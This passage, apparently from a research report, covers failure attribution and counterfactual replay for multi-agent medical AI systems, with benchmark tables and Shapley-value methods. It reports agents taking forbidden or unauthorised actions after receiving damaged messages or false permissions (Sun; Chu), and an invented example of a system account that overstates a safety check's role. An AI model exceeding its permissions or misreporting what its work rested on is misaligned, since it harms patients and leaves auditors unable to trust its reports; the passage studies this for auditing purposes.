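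| Method | Agent, shorter logs | Step, shorter logs | Agent, longer logs | Step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Liao and colleagues' method, with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

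The best models named the right agent in two-thirds to four-fifths of cases, but they named the right step only about half the time in shorter logs and less often in longer ones. Recent models did about as well without a special method as GPT-4o did with one. Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so the result on a single longer log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points.

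Fuller logs make it easier to trace a failure to the right agent and step. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 new failures with complete records. An AI agent that searched these records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures were about 54% and 17%. The searching agent was also told the correct answer to each task, which a hospital usually wouldn't know. Without that answer, its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for agents and from 30.3% to 26.1% for steps. The models in this test are older than those in the table, so current ones would probably score higher.

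Which agent is responsible for an error also depends on the definition of "responsible". Suppose the diagnosing agent misreads the cholesterol result and the checking agent fails to notice. Liao and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is the misreading. A developer who wants to prevent the error needs this definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because its job was to catch such mistakes and the run could still have been saved. Their definition is the one a developer needs to find out why the safeguard failed.

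Experts disagree as well. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled every step of 289 logs and disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that benchmarks with one correct answer have made models look worse than they are by marking reasonable answers as wrong. It ranks the steps by how many experts blamed each one, which seems a better standard when a failure has more than one plausible cause. Agreement is higher about agents than about steps. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' first round of labelling, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

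These benchmarks only partly fit the problem of explanations. They contain no successful runs, but a patient with a correct diagnosis may also want to know where it came from. The agent that caused a failure may also not be the one that made the decision. For example, if the writing agent misstated a correct diagnosis, it would be responsible for the failure even though the diagnosing agent made the decision. The benchmarks also test an outside model that reads the log, so a high score doesn't mean that the system's own account names the right agent.

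### Replaying the run with one message changed

A more direct way to find out whether an agent's message mattered is to change it and run the rest of the system again. An evaluator could do this in four steps:

1. Save the run up to the message in question.
2. Change that message only, for example by replacing it with neutral text.
3. Run the later agents many times with the original message and many times with the changed one.
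4. Compare how often each answer occurs.

Suppose the patient's final account includes the sentence "We confirmed your diagnosis against clinical guidelines." In this invented example, the system diagnoses heart disease in 46 of 50 reruns with the checking agent's real message, and in 45 of 50 when that message is replaced with "Check complete". The content of the check made almost no difference, so the account overstates its role. If changing the patient's age from 62 to 41 in the diagnosing agent's input lowers the count to 6 of 50, then age was decisive and the account should have mentioned it.

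Sun and colleagues replayed 64 damaged messages in this way, each with two different set-ups of the receiving agent. With the damaged messages, the agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full warning reduced this to zero. Leaving the messages damaged but telling the agent to check for authorisation before acting reduced it to 1.6%. Both changes made the system's behaviour safer, but the second left the damage in the record that an auditor would read.

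Chu's replays show that an unsupported sentence in a message may or may not affect what agents do. Replacing false permissions with neutral filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu's pre-planned test of unsupported restrictions found no significant effect (p = 0.58). The analysis of false permissions was not planned in advance, so its results are weaker evidence than they appear.

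Hand-edited messages can differ from those the receiving agents normally get, and that alone may change the answer. Two methods avoid this by having the agent produce the alternatives. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, which keeps everything before a message fixed, samples other messages that the same agent might have sent, and measures the effect on the result. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a single step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

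Changing one message at a time can still miss a decisive reason when two agents supply it. If both the diagnosing and the checking agent report the patient's age, deleting it from just one message doesn't change the outcome, so each agent seems irrelevant. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such cases with Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. The evaluator adds the agents' contributions one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much the outcome changes when each is added. In this example, whichever agent comes first produces the whole change and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

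The calculation can take a lot of computing. With four agents there are 16 combinations of contributions to test, and with ten there are 1,024. Each combination needs many reruns. A hospital could reserve the calculation for a sample of cases, or for cases where single changes have no effect. The reruns also need a safe copy of any outside tools, so that they don't, for example, order a second blood test.

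A replay shows what influenced the answer, but the evaluator still has to check whether the final account reports those influences. To do this, the evaluator can adapt simulatability gain by asking observers to predict which changed messages reverse the diagnosis.
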